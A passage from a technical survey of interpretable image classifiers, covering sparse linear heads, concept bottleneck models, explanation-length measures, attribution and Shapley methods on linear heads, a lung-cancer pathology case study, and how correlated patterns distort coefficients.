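Here $s_{ij}$ is the standardised score of pattern $j$ in image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is large when a pattern is much stronger or weaker than average in the images of one class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and stripes average two standard deviations above the mean in zebra photographs. The sum divided by $N$ is then 0.2. If no other pattern has a larger sum for the zebra class, stripes enter the zebra logit first, when $\alpha\lambda$ drops below 0.2.

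Wong and colleagues then lower $\lambda$ through 100 values to a thousandth of its starting value, about 7% at a time. The solver begins each fit from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. As the penalty weakens, more inputs get nonzero coefficients, until the head is nearly dense. The order in which they enter is a rough guide to how useful they are.

This procedure is old, but the standard software could not handle ImageNet. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver for graphics processors called GLM-SAGA, and most later papers on sparse concept models use it. It works through the images in small batches. A gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the images, so the solver remembers each image's most recent prediction error and uses it to cancel much of the noise. After every step it applies the penalty directly:

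$$w \leftarrow \frac{\mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-t_1,\,0)}{1+t_2}$$

The threshold $t_1$ comes from the L1 part and $t_2$ from the L2 part. With $t_1 = 0.1$, a coefficient of 0.35 shrinks to about 0.25, and one of 0.07 becomes exactly zero. Ordinary deep-learning optimisers lack this step and handle the L1 penalty poorly.

In a test with 50,000 small images and 2,048 activations, computing a full path took almost 13 hours with the older software and 33 minutes with GLM-SAGA. The older software was faster with only 1,000 or 2,000 images. A full path for ImageNet took about six hours.

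The developer then has to choose one model from the path, which determines how long the explanations are. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and take the sparsest model whose accuracy on them is no more than 5% below the best. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, pick a target number of coefficients per class, follow the path until they are close to it, and delete the smallest coefficients to reach it exactly.

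### Sparse heads in 2021

Wong and colleagues' sparse head for a standard ResNet-50 used about 20 activations per ImageNet class and classified 72.2% of test images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the dense head.

They also tested whether the largest coefficients account for a head's accuracy by keeping, for each class, only the ten activations with the largest coefficients, and then only the others. Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene. The "robust" networks had extra training to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the image.

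| Network | Head | All activations | Top ten only | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | Dense | 77.1% | 72.4% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | Sparse | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
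| Places-10, ResNet-50 | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

The dense heads have many redundant inputs. On Places-10, the top ten activations are enough for full accuracy, but the head does almost as well without them, so a list of the ten would not explain well what the head depends on. The sparse heads do base their decisions on a few inputs, and their accuracy collapses without the top ten. The robust network is a partial exception even after sparse training, since its accuracy is 14 points lower with only its top ten activations. The sparsity penalty produces this reliance on a few inputs, so it tells us little about how the original dense heads decided.

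Online workers guessed the sparse head's choice 63% of the time, but the experiment used a robust network. Robust networks produce clearer visualisations, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. The sparse head also used 39 activations per class on average, and the workers saw five of them. They did better when the right answer was a photograph of the class itself (72%) than when it showed something else (57%), but both rates were well above chance.

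The same paper tested sparse heads as a debugging tool. In one experiment, workers looked at photographs from two classes that shared an activation and tried to describe what the photographs had in common. They found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse head than with the dense one. Some patterns were in the background, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences and water into photographs of other things, the sparse head changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", while the dense head did so only in some cases.

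Another experiment found that, for 26% of the images the robust network with a sparse head misclassified, setting one activation to zero corrected the prediction. Workers who knew neither the true nor the predicted class compared a visualisation of that activation with the image. They judged that the two matched in 71% of cases, against 17% for a randomly chosen activation. So in most of these errors, the network had responded to something people could also see in the picture.

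### Five reasons from a long list

Many systems skip the sparse training and display only the largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues checked whether this is safe, using classifiers trained on the 200 bird species. They deleted all but the five largest coefficients for each class and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, about five coefficients per class | 0.12% |
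| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

Suppose the five largest coefficients favour "sparrow" over "finch" by 1.5 in total, and 200 small ones favour "finch" by 0.01 each. The model predicts "finch", because the small contributions add up to 2.0. A reader who saw only the top five coefficients would expect "sparrow".

The figure for VLG-CBM is close to zero by construction, since its head had only about five coefficients per class. The result for label-free CBM is more informative, because half its predictions changed even though its head was already sparse. That head was fitted with GLM-SAGA but not limited to a handful of coefficients. A sparsity penalty makes a top-five list reliable only if it is strong enough to leave about five coefficients.

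*CI-CBM* (2026), which learns new classes in stages and normally uses a sparse head, shows the effect in a single image. Without the sparsity penalty, it still classified the image correctly, but each of the top concepts contributed very little, and the lower-ranked concepts together outweighed them.

### Two ways to count reasons

Srivastava and colleagues proposed a measure of explanation length, partly as a curb on leakage. The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero coefficients per class:

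$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\{w_{kj}\neq 0\}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which lets a user inspect every concept behind a class.

A low NEC is restrictive when there are few classes. With seven classes and an NEC of 5, the whole model can use at most 35 concepts. A low NEC also works poorly for classes with varied images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives the example of pineapples, which appear in ImageNet both peeled and growing in fields. The class needs concepts for both cases, even though only some of them are needed for any one photograph.

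The paper therefore counts contributions instead of coefficients. For one image and one class, take the absolute contributions $|w_{kj}s_j|$, sort them from largest to smallest, and count how many it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of their total. The Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) is the average of this count over all images and classes. Here is an invented pineapple class with six coefficients, all non-zero, and the absolute contributions in two photographs:

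| Pattern | Whole fruit | Sliced fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond-patterned skin | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Spiky leaves | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| Yellow flesh | 0.05 | 2.60 |
| Ring shape | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| Rows of plants | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tin can | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 5.00 | 5.00 |

This class adds six to the NEC count. With $\tau$ at 95%, an explanation has to cover 4.75, and two patterns reach 4.80 in either photograph, so the NCC count is two. With $\tau$ at 100%, the two measures are equal, provided no score is exactly zero.

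An NCC of 5 is an average, so some decisions need more than five concepts. The average also covers all classes, including those the model didn't predict. The paper mentions the option of averaging over the predicted class alone, which might suit a user who sees explanations only for that class.

### What short explanations cost in 2026

The same paper introduced NCC to test a new system, the mechanistic concept bottleneck model, which turns a trained network into a concept-based one. A sparse autoencoder first finds patterns in the network's activations. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, then names each pattern based on ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and is not allowed to use class names. The pipeline then merges concepts whose names mean nearly the same thing.

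GPT-4.1 marks each named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and a new layer on the frozen backbone is trained to predict those marks. The layer's standardised outputs are the concept scores. The pipeline classifies with these instead of the autoencoder's scores because a name is only a guess about what a pattern responds to. GLM-SAGA then fits the sparse head on the concept scores, with $\lambda$ tuned to give the desired NCC. ImageNet needed 2,648 concepts, and labelling images for them cost about $370.

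The table shows accuracy at an NCC of 5 with $\tau$ at 95%, and the average over six NCC values from 5 to 30. Balanced accuracy gives rare types of skin lesion the same weight as common ones.

| Dataset | Original network | NCC of 5 | Average, NCC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 70.1% | 71.5% |

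On ImageNet, label-free CBM reached only 62.2% at the same NCC, and the better of two versions of Discover-then-Name reached 60.2%, though with a different backbone. Keeping explanations short used to reduce accuracy much more than it does now. A loss of three or four points may be acceptable for sorting photographs of birds or household objects. The loss of almost seven points on skin lesions is harder to accept, because people most want explanations for that kind of task.

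Most of the ImageNet loss probably comes from replacing activations with named concepts, not from sparsity. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, quote results for an equally accurate ImageNet network whose head used the raw activations. It scored 76.1% with a dense head and 74.4% with a sparse one. If the sparsity levels are comparable, using few inputs accounts for less than half of the four-point loss.

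Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of those concepts. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 dropped to 56.8%. The open-source model gave more generic names, so the pipeline merged more of them, leaving 1,768 concepts. Accuracy on birds fell much less, to 71.4%.

The explanations are short. For a photograph labelled "bridegroom", the largest contribution was +4.07 for a bride in a white dress holding a bouquet, followed by people in formal dress (+2.06) and a man's suit jacket (+1.62). The top five concepts added 9.48 to the logit, and the other 2,643 together added 0.26. In a skin-lesion example, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

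### Choosing patterns image by image

A model with five coefficients per class can still use thousands of concepts per image. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) counts a concept as active in an image if its score is nonzero and at least one class has a nonzero coefficient for it. By that count, VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5 used an average of 3,019 concepts per ImageNet photograph. The number is high because different classes use different concepts and the scores are rarely exactly zero.

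How much this matters depends on the question. Explaining why the zebra logit is high requires only the zebra coefficients, but fully explaining the prediction requires every class's coefficients, because the predicted class is the one with the largest of 1,000 logits. *FaCT* (2025) finds that, in its own concept-based networks, 80% of the positive contribution to one logit comes from far fewer concepts than are active in the image.

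Schrodi and colleagues' system, UCBM, shortens the list for each image directly. It finds concepts with CRAFT's matrix factorisation and scores them by cosine similarity. A selection step then keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$\ell = W\,\mathrm{TopK}(s - o) + b$$

The system learns the offsets $o$, one per concept, along with the coefficients $W$, which still carry an elastic-net penalty. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so the system also switches off concepts at random during training, which spreads the decision over more of them.

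With 42 of 3,000 concepts active, UCBM classified 79.3% of ImageNet images correctly. The same system without selection reached 79.8%, so selection lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. The original network reached 80.9%. On birds, UCBM reached 75.0% against the original network's 76.7%, but about a third of the concepts were active in each image. In a user study, participants strongly preferred UCBM's explanations to those of label-free CBM.

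Selection makes the coefficients less informative. A pattern's contribution to a plain weighted sum depends only on its own score, but UCBM can drop a pattern because other patterns scored higher, even if its own score has not changed. A coefficient of +3 for stripes therefore means that stripes add 3 per unit of score only if their score is among the 42 highest.

Panousis and colleagues had earlier argued that a fixed set of concepts per class is too rigid, and used a learned on-off switch for each concept and image. With a CLIP backbone, their model kept about 7% of 4,505 concepts per ImageNet photograph, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.3%. But a separate calculation on the full list of activations sets the switches, so a list of contributions does not explain why a concept was on or off. The method was also less sparse when Schrodi and colleagues put such switches into UCBM, where about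 2,000 of the 3,000 concepts stayed active.

The most accurate setting is often a poor choice for explanation. *Clarity* (2026) compared methods of making concept scores sparse, using bird and scene images that humans had annotated with the concepts present. The most accurate models often activated many concepts that the annotations did not support.

### Exactly five features per class

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, fix the length of the explanation in advance. They object that GLM-SAGA improves a head step by step and can settle on a poor selection of features. Their method selects features and assigns them to classes in a single optimisation problem. It favours features that correlate with their classes, penalises features that resemble each other, and forbids any two classes from having the same set. For the 200 bird species it typically keeps 50 of 2,048 features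 and gives each class five. Every coefficient is then 0 or 1, so the logit is a plain sum:

$$\ell_k = \sum_{j\in S_k} s_j$$

where $S_k$ is the set of five features for class $k$. The backbone then trains further with these sets fixed, and its features adapt to them. Classes become easy to compare. In one example, the model's sets for Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a feature for the head. The price is that the further training changes the backbone, so the explanation belongs to a new network.

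*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) reports that allowing more than five features per class brings no significant gain in accuracy on the datasets tested. This is good evidence that a few features are enough for the decision if the backbone is free to adapt. The paper also finds that the features each encode more than one concept. In a QPM trained on a mixture of bird and car photographs, some features responded both to a part of certain birds and to a part of certain cars.

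Even with only five features, a high score on one of them could mean either of two unrelated things. To fix this, the researchers split each feature into separate concepts and assigned each class only the concepts it shows. They tested the split model by having it output a list of candidate classes long enough to include the right one 88% of the time. On ImageNet, its lists were 66% as long as the unsplit model's, which suggests that the mixed features had been adding support for the wrong classes. In the bird-and-car mixture, a simpler way of splitting worked best at about two concepts per feature.

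## From a coefficient to an importance score

Even when a sparse head shortens an explanation to five patterns, it may still be unclear which one matters most. Researchers use "importance" for several different measures, which can rank the same patterns differently.

An invented classifier that tells zebras from horses shows the differences. It is a logistic regression over three patterns with standardised scores, so a score of 0 is an average amount:

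$$\ell = -1.0 + 2.0\,s_{\text{stripes}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{grass}} - 0.3\,s_{\text{mane}}$$

A positive logit means "zebra". A close-up photograph scores 1.5 for stripes, 2.0 for grass and 1.0 for mane. Its logit is −1.0 + 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 2.7, which gives a probability of 0.94 that the animal is a zebra.

### Four quantities

The coefficient is the change in the logit when a pattern's score rises by one and the other scores stay the same. (Real patterns often rise and fall together, so "the other scores stay the same" is a bigger assumption than it sounds.)

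The odds multiplier is $e^{w_j}$. The odds of "zebra" are its probability divided by the probability of "horse", and one more standard deviation of stripes multiplies them by $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4. The probability of "zebra" rises by a smaller factor, for example from 50% to 88% or from 90% to 98.5%.

The contribution, $w_j s_j$, is specific to one photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that people who work with linear models regularly inspect these products to debug predictions. In the close-up, stripes contribute +3.0, grass +1.0 and mane −0.3. Setting the grass score to its average of 0 lowers the logit from 2.7 to 1.7 and the probability from 0.94 to 0.85. The same contribution can change the probability more in a less clear-cut photograph. Adding 1.0 to a logit of −0.5, for example, raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62.

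Importance over a dataset summarises the contributions in many photographs. A common choice is the mean absolute contribution:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |w_j s_{ij}|$$

Without the absolute values, the positive and negative contributions of a standardised score would cancel exactly over the training images, so every pattern would have an importance of zero.

The ranking is different for a second photograph, which shows a distant zebra in tall grass. Its stripes are blurred to grey (0.2), plenty of grass is in view (2.0), and its mane is hidden (−1.5). The logit is 0.85 and the probability is 0.70.

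| Quantity | Stripes | Grass | Mane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Odds multiplier | 7.4 | 1.6 | 0.74 |
| Contribution, close-up | +3.0 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Contribution, distant zebra | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.45 |

Stripes have by far the largest coefficient but the smallest contribution to the second prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example of the same reversal. Suppose that putting $x_1$ dollars into one investment and $x_2$ into another produces a capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ after ten years. An extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produces $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

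The ranking over a dataset can differ again. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows stripes and half show grass, with each pattern treated as either present or absent and the coefficients still 2.0 and 0.5. The mean absolute contribution is 0.40 for stripes and 0.50 for grass. Grass ranks first because it is common, even though stripes determine the classification of nearly every photograph in which they appear.

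Fel and colleagues, in their 2023 comparison of discovery methods, avoid some of this by splitting class-level importance into prevalence and reliability. Prevalence is how often a pattern is the most important one in an image, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top pattern in 90% of images. A pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, with the network right on only 40% of the images where it was the top pattern. An average contribution would have hidden this difference.

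### A change of units

Changing a feature's units changes both its coefficient and its odds multiplier. If the stripe score were measured in hundredths of a standard deviation, its coefficient would be 0.02 instead of 2.0 and its odds multiplier 1.02 instead of 7.4, but the contributions and predictions would stay the same.

Standardising gives every pattern a comparable unit, but that unit depends on the set of images used. If the raw stripe score has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the training images, a coefficient of 2.0 per standard deviation equals 10 per raw unit. In a set of images where stripes vary twice as much, the same model has a standardised coefficient of 4.0. A larger standardised coefficient in one study than in another may therefore reflect only a more varied set of images.

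### Only differences between classes count

The predictions of a softmax head do not uniquely determine its coefficients. Adding the same number $c_j$ to pattern $j$'s coefficient for every class changes all the logits of an image by $c_j s_j$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same.

The zebra model could become a softmax head with separate coefficients for "zebra" and "horse". Here are three versions of its grass coefficients:

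| Version | Grass, "zebra" | Grass, "horse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| B | +5.0 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

All three versions give the same probabilities for every photograph. But a list of reasons for "zebra" would rank grass below stripes in version A and above them in version B, and would show grass as evidence against "zebra" in version C.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that a single class's logits are "meaningless on their own". *Beyond Softmax* (2025) examines what this means for class activation maps, which are heatmaps built from a head's coefficients. A shift can inflate one feature's share of the map and can make evidence for a class look like evidence against it.

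There are two simple remedies. One is to explain a choice between two classes, using the difference between their coefficients. The other, from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), is to subtract each pattern's mean coefficient across the $C$ classes:

$$\bar w_{kj} = w_{kj} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{m=1}^{C} w_{mj}$$

In all three versions, grass then has a coefficient of +0.25 for "zebra" and −0.25 for "horse".

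Heads trained with a sparsity penalty are less exposed to this problem. Different shifts give the same predictions but different penalties, so training converges to the shift with the smallest penalty. For a nearly pure L1 penalty, that shift makes a pattern's median coefficient across the classes about zero. With 1,000 classes, a positive coefficient in a sparse head therefore means that the pattern favours this class over a typical one. A rewritten head has no such penalty on its pattern coefficients and keeps the shift from the original training, so it is safer to subtract the mean before interpreting them.

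### Absence as evidence

The distant zebra's mane contributes +0.45 even though the photograph shows almost no mane, because both the score and the coefficient are negative.

The arithmetic is correct, and absence can be a good reason, as when a doctor rules out a disease because the patient lacks its main symptom. But every photograph lacks most of the patterns in a large dictionary, so a reader learns little about the picture from a list of missing ones, like the list for the great grey shrike. Such a list is probably also harder to check, since nobody can point to a missing pattern. And a negative standardised score means only that the pattern scored below average, so it may still be visible.

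*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses the label "NOT" for these cases in two ways. In diagrams of a whole class, "NOT" marks a concept with a negative coefficient, which counts against the class. In explanations of a single image, it marks a concept with a negative score, whose absence may count for or against the class. A reader who confuses the two can get the direction of the evidence backwards.

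### Why attribution methods agree on a linear head

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. Most of them originally assigned credit to pixels, and on deep networks they often disagree. Fel and colleagues apply them to pattern scores instead. Many of these methods compare the image with a baseline, a set of scores $s'$ that stands for the lack of evidence. On a linear head, three well-known methods come down to the same formula:

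- **Gradient times input** multiplies each score by the rate at which the logit changes with it. On a linear head that rate is always $w_j$, so the result is $w_j s_j$.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the rate along a straight line from the baseline to the image's scores, then multiplies by the distance. The rate never changes, so the result is $w_j(s_j - s'_j)$.
- **Occlusion** replaces one score with its baseline value and records how far the logit falls. The other terms cancel, which again leaves $w_j(s_j - s'_j)$.

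With a baseline of zero, all three equal the contribution. Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods and two others, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer, are equivalent on any linear model. Linear models are also the only ones where the attributions of any group of inputs always add up to the change in output from removing that group. When inputs interact, one number per input can't describe the effect of removing every combination of them.

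The methods agree on logits but not on probabilities. For the close-up, every method gives grass a contribution of 1.0 to the logit. For the probability, gradient times input gives grass 6 percentage points, occlusion gives 9 and integrated gradients gives 18. These results differ because the function that converts logits to probabilities is curved, and each method accounts for the curvature differently.

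Some methods give other answers even for the logit. Fel and colleagues show that plain gradients and their smoothed version, SmoothGrad, return the coefficient and ignore the score. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, returns zero for every pattern because the gradient of a linear head is constant. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which it computes by randomly scaling the patterns down and measuring how much of the output's variance each one causes. On a linear head, a pattern's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all squared contributions. In the close-up, this gives stripes 89%, grass 10% and mane 1%, compared with 70%, 23% and 7% of the total absolute contribution. Squaring exaggerates the top pattern's lead and hides that the mane counts against "zebra".

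Fel and colleagues also prove that contributions are optimal importance scores by three measures when the patterns come from the penultimate layer, which feeds directly into the linear head. The deletion test sets pattern scores to zero, starting with the most important, and tracks how fast the logit falls. The insertion test starts with every score at zero and restores the patterns one by one. The third test removes random groups of patterns and correlates the change in the logit with the group's total importance. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method based on random masks) are optimal on all three, and the correlation in the third test is exactly 1.

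This result is weaker than it may sound, because removing the largest terms of a plain sum first always lowers the total fastest. The theorem also concerns only one class's logit, so the softmax problem still applies. In version B of the zebra head, grass contributes 10 to the close-up's "zebra" logit, and the deletion test would remove it first. But grass also contributes 9 to the "horse" logit, so removing it changes the gap between the classes by only 1, whereas removing stripes changes the gap by 3. Finally, the tests edit the pattern scores, not the photograph, so they do not show how the original network would respond if the grass were missing from the image.

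### What the baseline changes

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that blaming something for an outcome implies a comparison with a baseline in which the cause is absent. They suggest a black image as the baseline for an object recognition network that takes pixels as input. For pattern scores, two natural baselines are an average photograph and a photograph with none of the patterns.

The choice can reorder the reasons. Suppose a photograph with no stripes, grass or mane would score −1.0, −0.8 and −2.0. The distant zebra then has two equally correct explanations:

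| | Compared with average | Compared with absence |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +0.40 | +2.40 |
| Grass | +1.00 | +1.40 |
| Mane | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| Logit of the baseline | −1.00 | −2.80 |
| Logit of the photograph | +0.85 | +0.85 |

This photograph has little evidence for "zebra" except its grass when compared with an average photograph, because its stripes are barely stronger than usual. The stripes, though blurred, become the strongest evidence when the comparison is with a photograph that has none of the patterns. The mane changes from a reason for "zebra" to a weak reason against it.

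We cannot determine the right baseline from the predictions. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adjusting a network's bias can exactly cancel a constant added to its inputs, giving two networks with the same weights and outputs. Adjusting the bias can also cancel a shift in the zero point of a pattern score, leaving the predictions unchanged.

For matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, whose raw scores are never negative, zero is a natural baseline because it means the method did not detect the pattern. Each contribution then has the same sign as its coefficient. A pattern's absence never appears as a separate reason, and its effect is included in the baseline logit instead. Cosine similarities have no clear point at which a pattern is absent, so the average is usually a more practical baseline for them.

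### When Shapley values agree

Shapley values are another popular way to divide a prediction among the scores. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a classifier, it introduces the scores one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output.

The result depends on what the method assumes about scores it has not yet added. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers. The interventional version draws the missing scores without regard to the known ones. On a linear model, it gives

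$$\phi_j = w_j\,(s_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the pattern's average score. This is the contribution with the average as its baseline, and for standardised scores it is simply $w_j s_j$. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, normally uses this version in practice.

The observational version estimates the missing scores from the known ones, so a high stripes score would raise the expected grass score. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that this version gives the same formula for a linear model if the inputs are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the condition. When patterns are correlated, the observational version spreads credit among them and can credit a pattern the model does not use. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received some importance in a model predicting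 death within five years, even though they had left it out of the model.

The interventional version is better for explaining what a classifier computes. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, setting each applicant's features to their averages in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable because that ranking puts the largest contributions first, but the test still shows how poorly the other ranking can reflect what the model computes.

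### Tissue patterns in lung cancer

Pathologists have applied this kind of explanation to patterns that nobody defined in advance. Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning*, divided microscope slides of tumours into square tiles about 0.45 mm across. They trained a backbone on 250,000 unlabelled tiles to produce similar activations for distorted copies of the same tile. They then used a clustering algorithm to group tiles with similar activations, and treated each cluster as a pattern.

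A patient's score for a pattern is the share of their tissue that it covers. For lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, about 411,000 tiles from 452 patients produced 46 patterns. Three pathologists, all co-authors of the study, independently examined 100 random tiles from each pattern and described the growth pattern, the amount of supporting tissue and the number of immune cells. Most patterns matched features pathologists already had names for, including all six classical growth patterns of this cancer. Others showed normal lung, cartilage or folds in the tissue.

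The researchers then fitted linear models to the pattern scores:

| Task | Model | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell cancer | Logistic regression | Public slides from hospitals not used in training | AUC 0.930 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell cancer | Logistic regression | 138 slides from New York University | AUC 0.990 |
| Overall survival | Cox regression | Public collection | C-index 0.60 |
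| Overall survival | Cox regression | 276 New York patients | C-index 0.65 |
| Survival without recurrence | Cox regression | The same 276 patients, cross-validated | C-index 0.74 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random slide of one cancer above a random slide of the other. Cox regression uses a weighted sum to predict risk over time, and the C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the Cox model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. The logistic regression used a different clustering from the one that produced the 46 patterns, so the pathologists' descriptions apply to the patterns in the survival models.

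The recurrence model also did better than the grading system pathologists use. On 256 graded slides, its C-index was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the grade, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The C-index for overall survival was only 0.60, which is too low for the model's reasons to be very informative about one patient's prospects.

Claudio Quiros and colleagues interpreted the models mainly with SHAP values instead of raw coefficients, partly because the usual confidence intervals for coefficients can be too narrow when training includes a penalty. They calculated the SHAP values on the test patients in each of five cross-validation rounds to check that a pattern's effect was consistent. They also reported hazard ratios, the Cox equivalent of odds multipliers, for the survival models, and these led to similar conclusions.

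Solid tumour growth with few immune cells raised the predicted risk of recurrence, while inflamed tissue and slower-growing tumour patterns lowered it. These associations agree with what pathologists already knew, so the model is less likely to have relied on differences between hospitals or staining methods. They do not show that the tissue patterns cause recurrence.

In the explanation for one patient, whose cancer returned 37 months after surgery, the presence of two kinds of solid growth raised the predicted risk, and so did the absence of scarred lung tissue with immune cells. Absence is easier to interpret here than in the photograph of the shrike, because pathologists know that immune cells are a good sign and would look for them anyway.

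The coefficients do have a version of the softmax problem. A patient's tissue shares add up to 100%, so one pattern's share can't grow unless others shrink. To deal with this, the researchers replaced each share with the logarithm of its ratio to the geometric mean of all the patient's shares. Each patient's new scores add up to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient changes no prediction. The predictions therefore determine only the differences between coefficients, and the penalty determines which of the equivalent sets is used.

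Later work applied the method to other cancers. *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies* found 47 patterns in 435 colon cancer slides and confirmed that they recurred and predicted survival in 1,213 slides from a clinical trial. *A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning* used 3,446 slides of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs.

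## How correlated patterns distort coefficients

A coefficient describes how the classifier's output changes when one pattern's score changes and the others stay fixed. This rarely happens in photographs, because patterns such as stripes and hooves, or bright sun and hard shadows, tend to appear together. When scores are correlated, a classifier can predict well even though its coefficients are a poor guide to which patterns matter.

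### Duplicates and split patterns

The extreme case is two patterns with identical scores, $s_1 = s_2 = s$. Together they contribute

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,s$$

so only the sum of the coefficients affects the prediction. If the sum is 3.0, the coefficients could be 3.0 and 0, or 1.5 and 1.5, or even 10 and −7, and every photograph would get the same probability. In the last version, the second pattern looks like strong evidence against the class.

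The version that training produces depends on the penalty. An L2 penalty favours equal shares, because $1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$ is less than $3^2 = 9$. An L1 penalty is 3.0 for any split without a negative coefficient, so the solver may keep either pattern alone or any mixture of the two.

Exact duplicates are rare, but large dictionaries produce near-duplicates by splitting one visual feature into several patterns. Suppose a head has a coefficient of 3.0 for a single stripe pattern and 1.0 for grass. If a larger dictionary had six almost identical stripe patterns instead, an L2 penalty would give each about 0.5, and grass would have the largest coefficient. An L1 penalty might keep only one of the six, and a user would wonder why "stripes on fur" has a nonzero coefficient and "narrow stripes" does not. The classifier makes nearly the same decisions in all three cases.

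In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a network whose output depends only on the second of two identical features. A regression on the first feature alone gives a slope of 1 because the two always move together, but raising the first feature by itself does not change the output. They also compared such one-feature regressions with interventions in four language models. When they switched off single autoencoder features, the regressions correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for gradients. Many of the regressions' failures came from features that were active only at word positions the regression did not cover, so the gap may be smaller for an image classifier with one score per pattern.

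### Suppressors

With duplicates, both patterns are at least related to the class. A suppressor earns a coefficient without being related to it at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurements:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal that determines the class, and $d$ is a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. Subtracting one measurement from the other recovers the signal perfectly:

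$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

The best linear predictor therefore has weights of +1 and −1. The second measurement's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second measurement does not help predict the class on its own. Haufe and colleagues wrote about brain recordings, where $d$ might be a heartbeat that reaches two sensors. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

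In photographs, the disturbance could be lighting. A striped-texture score might also rise when branches cast bands of shadow across an animal, while a separate score measures only the shadows. In this example, zebras and horses are equally likely to stand under trees.

| Photograph | Stripes ($s$) | Shadow ($d$) | Texture score ($x_1$) | Shadow score ($x_2$) | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
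| Zebra, even light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
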